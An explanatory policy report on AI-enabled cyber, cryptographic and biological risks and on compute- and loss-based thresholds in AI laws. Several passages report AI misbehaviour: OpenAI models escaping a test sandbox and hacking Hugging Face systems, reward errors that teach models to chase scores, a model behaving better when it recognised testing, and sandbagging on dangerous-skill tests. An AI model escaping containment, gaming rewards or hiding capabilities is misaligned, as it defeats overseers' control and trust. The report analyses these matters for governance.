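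The dashboard also omits a lot of defensive work. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own products without telling anyone, and other companies have their own programmes. *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the project had dealt with 400 open-source flaws by October. But a patch protects only the people who install it, and Anthropic does not know how many have.

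A count of repairs can also overstate how much safer people are. Suppose a hospital's systems contain 100 serious flaws and attackers have an independent 5% chance of finding each one. The chance that they find at least one is over 99%. Repairing one in eight flaws hardly changes that, repairing half lowers it to 92%, and repairing 90 lowers it to 40%. Defenders therefore get much of the benefit only near the end, unless they can tell in advance which flaws attackers are most likely to find.

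### Signs that attackers are catching up

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. If that share holds, attackers are exploiting about twice as many flaws as before, or roughly 1,400 out of 100,000 compared with 700 out of 50,000. The larger total is still partly good news, since defenders have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

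VulnCheck also tracked 442 recorded flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. At a rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. Defenders may have repaired the flaws in time, or the flaws may have been of little use to attackers. The count is consistent with either explanation, and it excludes flaws that Anthropic has not yet made public.

Other people are finding many of the same flaws. According to VulnCheck, the number of findings Anthropic had marked as duplicates rose from 2 in September to 1,670 in November. Some of that rise may be due to Anthropic updating its ledger in large batches. But the company has also noticed more rediscovery and is changing its disclosure deadlines in response. From January 1, 2027, it will usually give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it publishes a serious flaw, and 45 days for others, according to its *Updating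 our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). Anthropic reasons that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too, so waiting 90 days no longer keeps it private.

If maintainers miss the shorter deadline, attackers can read about a flaw before it is fixed. Anthropic offers to negotiate longer periods where repairs are slow, as in critical infrastructure, and tries to include a suggested patch with each report. Anthropic is also slow to check its own findings. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a shortage of people to confirm what the models find, which is one reason the company now sends unchecked findings to projects that ask for them.

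According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Blanco cites, no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the use of GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against an immediate wave of them, but victims rarely know which model an attacker used, and someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers leaves no record with Z.ai. A month is also a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have investigators trace it.

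Glasswing gave defenders a head start, and they used it to repair hundreds of open-source flaws and an unknown number in the partners' own products. The evidence does not show that they had removed the danger by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Researchers could test this more directly by running GLM-5.3 on the software that Mythos Preview examined, in the versions that hospitals and power companies use, and counting the serious flaws it can still exploit.

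Defenders had also started to face the next level before they had dealt with this one. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that on August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned of a "limited window" of months to strengthen defences. Five days later, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A Lawfare column reached much the same conclusion as Toner, that governments should put less effort into restricting such models and more into securing their systems.

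### Cryptography

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them in recent months while testing unreleased models, and told the US government before the public. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics from the older systems and are designed to withstand quantum computers.

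Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency (NSA) had told the operators of the country's most sensitive networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography. Its existing rules already set a deadline of January 1, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own target dates from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner.

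Outsiders still do not know how much is at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, two older, very widely used systems. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a common version of RSA. Both can be right, because Prince was recommending a precaution that covered more than RSA-2048.

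A programmer can usually repair a software flaw by changing a few lines of code. But when the mathematics of an algorithm is weak, organisations have to replace the algorithm in every server, browser and device that relies on it, and two computers can use the new one only if both support it. Until they finish, they depend on nobody else finding the same weakness. Keeping the methods secret slows a second discovery but cannot prevent it, because the algorithms are public and anyone with a good enough model can study them. Even learning that a weakness exists helps other researchers a little, because they then know the search is worthwhile.

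This makes it a race between the switch and the second discovery. Suppose three other groups are looking, and each has an independent 2% chance a month of finding an attack. An organisation that switches in six months has a 70% chance of finishing before any of them succeeds. One that takes two years has a 23% chance. The real rates are unknown, but two companies finding weaknesses within months of each other suggests that a third could do so fairly soon. (They have not disclosed whether they found the same ones.)

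For some data the race began years ago. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information so that they can read it once they have the means. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed this problem as an inequality. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

where x is how many years the data must stay secret, y is how many years the switch takes, and z is how many years pass before an attacker can break the old system. If a hospital needs a year to switch and its records must stay private for ten, it is safe only if attackers need at least eleven years. Switching faster reduces y, but it does nothing for messages that someone has already recorded. Digital signatures, which prove for example that a software update is genuine, are easier to protect. A forged signature is no use against a device that has stopped accepting the old algorithm, so a switch that finishes in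 time removes most of that danger.

The replacements might have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. They also found a better attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought the timing could hardly be better, because the world was already replacing its older algorithms and could use AI to test the candidates first. His optimism depended on AI not breaking all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on. Otto stresses the ability to change algorithms quickly, which would help if another one failed.

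This is the best example so far of defenders acting on a leader's warning before any follower is known to have caught up. Outsiders can't calculate whether the defenders will finish in time without knowing the discovery dates, the names of the algorithms and the cost of an attack. If the leaders made their discoveries in September 2026 and followers trail them by the four to seven months measured for hacking, a follower could find the weaknesses between January and April 2027. That might be before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished switching, and would almost certainly be before most hospitals and banks have. The lag measured for hacking may not apply to cryptography, which depends more on mathematical research than ordinary hacking does.

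### Biology

Anthropic first applied its stricter biological safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed on July 17, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. Neither company had shown that its model was over the threshold. Anthropic could not rule it out, and OpenAI acted as a precaution. These dates therefore mark when the leaders began to act on the possibility.

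Two trials from that year give different impressions of how much the models helped. In Anthropic's trial, plans for acquiring a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high when their writers had access to Opus 4 as when they had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with AI models, 5.2% completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. So few people finished that the trial could not exclude a moderate benefit. Its pooled estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range extended from a lower likelihood of success to more than double.

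Followers came close on written tests within weeks, when OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. But the version that researchers had deliberately made dangerous still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. This evidence suggests that gpt-oss had not reached the threshold.

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in general ability to a closed model released seven months after Opus 4. GLM-5.2 is probably no longer behind Opus 4 in biology, but CAISI did not check whether the model's biology answers were correct. Researchers could make a better comparison by repeating the laboratory trial with novices, this time with a 2026 open-weight model.

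Some physical defences have improved and others have weakened. One that improved is the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins and found that the software missed many of the new versions. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The update spread much like a software patch, but it protects people only when a supplier screens its orders.

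Government action was slower. A presidential order in May 2025 required the White House science office to revise the federal framework for screening DNA orders within 90 days, but the office missed the deadline. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. Scientists can adapt mRNA vaccines to a new virus quickly, so the decision weakened one of the defences that would matter most against an unfamiliar pathogen.

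Biology therefore gives the claim the least support, although defenders have had more time there than in software or cryptography. The screening update shows that defenders can close a gap once researchers point it out. To judge whether society is safer overall, a regulator would need to know what share of DNA orders suppliers screen, how quickly health services would detect an outbreak, and how soon a vaccine could reach most people. If those figures have barely changed since May 2025, an open-weight model that gives a novice the kind of help Anthropic worried about then would be about as dangerous now.

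## Whether training compute can stand for a danger level

Where defences have not caught up, regulators need to find every new model that reaches a known dangerous level, including models from companies they have never heard of. They can't run weeks of hacking and biology tests on every model, so several laws use training compute to decide which models deserve attention. Compute works fairly well for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of danger because the compute needed for any given capability falls every year.

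### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler considered training compute the most suitable measure for choosing which general-purpose models to examine. One reason is that a developer can work it out in advance from the planned size of the model and its training text. For a language model, it is roughly

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens of text takes about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a company that rents out chips knows how many it supplied and for how long.

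Training compute also rises with capability, at least among models built with the same methods, as Ho and colleagues found for Meta's Llama families. It rises with cost too. If a rented chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second and costs $2 an hour, training with 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. A developer that can pay that much can also pay for safety tests, while a university laboratory will never come near the threshold.

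A fixed training compute threshold can burden developers of harmless models or miss dangerous models. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, and it happens more often each year.

### Why a fixed number cannot mark a fixed capability

If better methods reduce the compute needed for a capability by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / *a*^*t* FLOP after *t* years. The table uses the central estimate, *a* = 6, and a slower rate, *a* = 3, for comparison. The costs assume constant chip prices.

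| When the developer trains | Compute needed (a = 6) | Cost (a = 6) | Compute needed (a = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10^25 | $23 million | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10^24 | $3.9 million | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10^23 | $640,000 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the first developer to reach the capability but miss almost everyone who reached it later. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also cover developers who reached the capability within about 15 months of the first if the compute required falls sixfold a year, or within 25 months if it falls threefold a year. After that, the law would cover only models more capable than the original one.

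The bottom rows of the table probably exaggerate the fall in required compute, because many improvements save less compute in small training runs than in large ones. Davidson (2026) also makes this point in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* If yearly gains shrink as the requirement falls, for example from sixfold to fourfold to 2.5-fold, the capability would need 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP in the third year, almost four times the figure in the table.

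Experiments at very small scale also point to slower gains. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10^19 FLOP per model. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods by a factor of 3.7. If the two savings multiply, compute needs fell about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Even at that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need less than 10^25 in under four years. The large gains from data also make it easier for followers to catch up, because anyone can download a better public dataset without doing the research behind it.

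### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, made the same point on X, and that the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

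David Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP when he argued that a line at 10^25 was 100 times too low. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26. But Anthropic did not name the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought they could include Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest model families, and probably Opus 5.5. Nesov's calculations use guesses of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5 and about 1.5 × 10^27 for the larger model that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. If those guesses are right, Sacks's figure fits Anthropic's next model better than its current ones. The disclosure does not cover OpenAI, Google or xAI, and one of them may have used 10^27 already.

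A training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP is a poor way to sort models by capability, whichever Claude models fell below it. Grok 3, which crossed the threshold in February 2025, scores 139 on Epoch AI's general capability index, while every Claude model in the index released between January and July 2026 scores at least 152. A rule that covered only models above 10^26 FLOP would include Grok 3 and leave out some much stronger models.

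Kaplan expects the problem to get worse. Even a developer that put no limits on its research might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. Maldonado warned that the same threshold would soon cover a couple of hundred models. Both could be right, in which case the law would cover many inefficiently trained models and few of the most capable ones.

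Anthropic has campaigned since June for a compute threshold of 10^25, so the disclosure supports the company's own position. But the disclosure also weakens the case for relying on compute at all, including at 10^25.

### What the total leaves out

Two models trained in the same month with the same compute can differ greatly in capability. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. The 22-point gap equals about 19 months of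 progress at the leaders' recent pace, which Epoch AI measured at 14 points a year.

A law can include reinforcement learning in the total, as Anthropic did. But every calculation counts equally toward the total, even though one in pretraining and one in reinforcement learning may add very different amounts of capability. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, then spends another 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning that makes it far better at hacking. The total rises by less than 6% and stays under 10^26.

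Training compute also excludes the calculations a model does when people use it, however long they run it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10^11 calculations to produce a token. An attacker who had it write ten million tokens on one problem would use about 2 × 10^18 calculations, a fifty-millionth of 10^26. Ten million tokens could be enough to try hundreds of approaches and keep the one that worked.

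A model's training compute leaves out even more when the model is distilled. If a developer uses 10^27 FLOP to train a large model and then 10^25 to train a small one on its answers, the small model's total includes none of the compute that produced those answers. A regulator could add a share of the large model's compute, but only if it knew where the answers came from. A follower that had trained on a rival model's answers without permission would have a strong reason to hide it. Nesov suspects that Anthropic itself partly distilled Opus 4.8 from a larger model, which would help explain how a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could be so capable.

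### A line that falls on a schedule

A legislature could deal with better training methods by writing a yearly reduction into the law. If the law divides the line by s every year and the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of a, then after t years the line is too high by a factor of

(a / s)^t

If lawmakers assume that the compute needed to build a dangerous model falls threefold each year, but it actually falls sixfold, their threshold will be eight times too high after three years. A developer could then build a dangerous model with an eighth of the compute that would bring it under the law. The opposite error would make the threshold eight times too low, so it would cover many harmless models. Since nobody knows the rate precisely, a schedule for lowering the threshold should not run for long without correction. A regulator could reset the threshold each year, based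 on the smallest amount of compute known to have produced a dangerous model, and use the schedule only if it missed a review.

The law would also have to specify which year's line applies to a model. Suppose a developer trains a harmless model in 2026 with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. A line that started at 10^26 and fell sixfold a year would drop below that figure in 2028, even though the model had become no more capable. The law could avoid this by comparing each model with the line in force when its developer last trained it.

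A falling threshold would also lose one of the main attractions of compute, which is that it spares small developers. At the sixfold rate, the threshold would correspond to $640,000 of computing after three years, which many startups and universities could afford. Sacks's objection about the burden on small companies would then apply much more strongly than it does at 10^25. Exempting those companies would reopen the gap that the falling threshold was meant to close. A less burdensome option is to impose only light requirements for crossing the threshold alone, such as a short test and a notice to the regulator.

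*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve AI capabilities, including experiments as well as the final training run. Kaplan's disclosure gives this some support, since he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company that needs little compute to train each model may use a lot to discover how to train it. But the proposal is a way to slow leaders down. A follower that copies published methods can reach a dangerous level without many experiments, so its total compute may remain small.

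### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested measuring the result of pretraining instead of the compute that went into it. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". If a model that has read the first three words gives "chocolate" a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the sum. If it gives only 5%, the token adds 3.0. A lower loss is better. (Perplexity, the word in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss.)

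OpenAI measured its models on private code from its own systems. GPT-4o had a loss of 0.904, which means it gave the right token a geometric mean probability of about 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761, or about 47%, and an unreleased model from November had reached 0.732.

Loss has a clear advantage over compute as a fixed limit. More chips, better data and better model designs can all reduce loss, so a developer that finds a way to pretrain an equally good model with less compute is still subject to the same limit. Developers can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, and it saturates more slowly than ordinary tests. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each promising not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

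A common limit needs a shared measurement, which does not yet exist. Anthropic reports a loss of 0.237 for Fable 5.2, less than a third of Astra's, but the companies used different tests, so the two losses are not directly comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss also depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −200. If one model divides the file into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but differences in training data would still affect the results. A model trained on a lot of similar code will do well on OpenAI's test whatever its other abilities. Patel and Han avoided loss for this reason and compared their models on question-answering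 tests.

### What the loss data show

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current loss, compared with less than four months at the new rate.

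The capability index did not speed up nearly as much, according to 机器之心. There are several possible reasons:

- OpenAI may have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The fast decline might then be temporary.
- Models may differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens while they solve a problem. METR researchers proposed this on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss reflects single predictions, so it would not pick up such differences.
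- The sudden change may come partly from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility, and that OpenAI admits its test text is short. Mowshowitz doubts it.

A model's loss does not reliably indicate its capability. Mowshowitz observed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in pretraining. Yet they are 27 points apart on Epoch AI's index. A regulator tracking only loss would have missed almost all of that progress.

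### Kaplan's objections to a loss limit

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which 机器之心 describes in detail. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's models show.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

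A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's data have the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet each had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also worries that developers could make their loss look worse without harming their products, for instance by changing how they finish pretraining or by training the model partly on a different objective. Customers do not buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure hardly hurts the developer. Making a model look weaker on a broad set of capability tests is harder, because the developer must either sell a worse product or lie about the results. Auditors are more likely to detect a lie than a slightly unusual training method.

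His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which might be less safe. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how one of them rewards the model can teach it to chase scores or misbehave. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But four models are not much evidence, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the test.

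Models with a lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan thinks stronger monitoring models can make up for this, but neither company has shown that they will.

The first objection matters most for finding dangerous followers. A follower can apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model that someone else published, so its dangerous model may have the same pretraining loss as a harmless one. The objection is weaker against Pachocki's proposal, since his limits would include other measurements. Loss could still give early warning that a model needs closer examination.

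### Testing capability directly

A law could use capability instead of training compute as its trigger. It would then cover a small distilled model that could guide a graduate through making a pathogen, however little compute its developer had used. Kaplan proposes keeping loss as an early warning and adding tests of whether a model can escape monitoring, measures of how much AI speeds up AI research, and capability scores measured after all training is finished.

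However, compute and loss figures are available earlier than capability test results. By the time anyone can test a finished model, its developer may have been using it internally for weeks, and it may already have been worth stealing.

The scores also depend on who does the testing. Fable 5 scores 162 on Epoch AI's index and 170 on Anthropic's version, a difference of about half a year's progress. Anthropic tests Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in the setup available to the public, so even the scores on Anthropic's version are not strictly comparable. A law that set a threshold of 155 would have to specify the version, the tools and the time allowed. It would also have to deal with uncertainty. Epoch AI scores Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0, with a 90% range from 153.3 to 156.6, so the regulator could not tell which side of the threshold the model was on.

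Tests may also stop working as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's quarterly review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

Kaplan's argument that developers would not want to look weak is less convincing for dangerous skills than for general ability. A developer could pass the test by training its model to refuse biology questions or answer them badly, and it would lose little business because few customers need help with pathogens. If an attacker could later reverse that training, the model would be as dangerous as one that had failed the test. The EU Code's rule that testers should have the version with the fewest safeguards is therefore especially important for these skills.

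Tests that thorough are too expensive to run on every model, so compute is still useful. Suppose 1,000 new models a year are above a low compute line, and 40 of them are dangerous. A full assessment costs $1 million and a short screening test costs $10,000. Fully assessing all 1,000 models would cost $1 billion. The table compares two ways of screening them first.

| Screening test | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
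|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict about what it flags** | 36 of 40 | 48 of 960 | $94 million | 4 |
| **Quick to flag** | 39 of 40 | 192 of 960 | $241 million | 1 |

These numbers are all invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. If a single missed model could contribute to a catastrophe, the more sensitive test may be worth the extra $147 million.

Screening by compute would still miss dangerous models below the threshold. A regulator could catch some of these models by also requiring a full assessment of any model that matches a known dangerous one on tests of the relevant skill, regardless of its training compute or who ran the tests. Independent researchers could run these tests on open-weight models within days of release, though people would already have copies by then.

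## How laws draw the line

Lawmakers have mostly chosen compute thresholds over tests of dangerous skills. California and New York regulate general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the European Union presumes that its strictest rules apply above 10^25 FLOP. These thresholds stay fixed until someone changes them, but the EU also compares each model with "the most advanced" ones, a standard that rises with the frontier.

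| Kind of definition | What brings a model under the law | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed** | A set amount of compute or a set level of capability | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act |
| **Relative** | Matching the best models of the day | The EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models, taken alone |
| **Mixed** | Either of the above, or a decision by a regulator | The EU AI Act as a whole |

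### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Everyone who trains such a model must publish a short report when they release it, with details such as its languages and intended uses, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a safety framework, assess their frontier models for catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using those models internally. A startup that had raised $2 billion from investors but had few sales would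 have only the first two duties.

SB 53 requires each large developer's safety framework to describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risks. The law therefore uses compute to choose which models to examine, much as Koessler and colleagues recommended, and leaves each large developer to decide what would be dangerous. It does not require developers that stay below 10^26 FLOP to look for danger.

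SB 53 also addresses the baseline problem by excluding from catastrophic risk any risk from information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore excuse its model's pathogen instructions if a textbook gives similar ones, but not if only a rival's model does.

The Legislature deliberately left out followers because it wanted to watch the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also found that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, but it postponed action, saying that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

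New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025, went a little further by also counting a model as frontier if its developer had spent more than $5 million on compute to distill it from a frontier model. At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so the clause could cover models distilled with 28 times less compute than the main threshold. The act would still have missed small companies, because its duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 dropped the coverage of distilled models and brought the law close to California's, with the same thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and $500 million.

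Illinois followed with SB 315, which adds outside audits. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to carrying out such laws, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years.

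### The incident that SB 53 missed

During internal hacking tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environment meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, according to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

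That phrase might suggest that the models had used less than 10^26 FLOP. If they had, OpenAI would have had no duty to report on them. But SB 53 would probably have missed the hack anyway, because only four kinds of event count as a critical safety incident:

- somebody gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
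- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

The Hugging Face hack caused no known deaths or injuries. The last kind of event is the closest match, but the models were in a test at the time, and the law makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception. A lawyer could argue that the exception did not apply because OpenAI had designed the test to provoke hacking, not deception. The state would still have had to find that the models had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

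Lowering the compute line to 10^25 would not have changed this. OpenAI asked for amendments to other parts of the law. It wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation, and wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A law can define the right models and still fail because its duties cover the wrong events.

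Newsom then asked a group of experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. Their recommendations, released on November 18, include safety standards set by the state, independent testing throughout a model's development, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. Johnson (2026) reports in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

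In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California promised baseline standards for "all AI developers". Taken literally, that would include followers of every size. The announcement also mentioned independent oversight of "powerful" models, so a bill would still have to define which models count as powerful. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

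### California's review of its definition

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the compute line each year, starting by January 1, 2027, and recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The state's register of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists that deadline but no completed review.

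The department must consider five things, set out in California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*:

1. the thresholds in federal law and international standards;
2. the views of companies, academics, open-source developers and government bodies;
3. whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will apply to them;
4. how simple the definition is to apply;
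5. whether outsiders can check that a model meets it.

Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP makes the last of these harder to satisfy. If experts outside a company can't tell whether its best models are above or below the threshold, a regulator needs access to the company's records.

The public could not have raised this point before the comment deadline. The department said it would review only comments that arrived before June 1, 2026, which was before the Hugging Face hack and six months before Anthropic's disclosure. The department can still use both, because the law requires it to assess recent evidence.

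SB 53 also directs the department to make sure the updated definition covers models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The threshold is therefore a fixed number that is to be updated relative to the frontier. The department might recommend raising it towards 10^27 FLOP if it judges the frontier by the largest training runs. It might recommend lowering it if it looks at the most capable models, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier were below the threshold. None of the five considerations concerns whether models from developers behind the frontier have become dangerous, although the department could raise that as evidence relevant to the law's purpose.

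The department can only advise, so its yearly recommendations keep the law current only if legislators act on them. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis. By September 2025 the bill no longer included that power, and in a later analysis the California State Assembly (2025) wrote that the department "may offer guidance to the Legislature". In *From veto to victory*, the law firm BCLP nevertheless credits the yearly review with keeping the law current, and quotes a draft of the expert study behind SB 53 that called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated".

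Some supporters of SB 53 also have doubts about how it defines a frontier model. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for relying on disclosure rather than rigid technical requirements, but lists that definition among its concerns.

### The EU's two standards

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in "the most advanced" general-purpose models. Article 51 also presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities.

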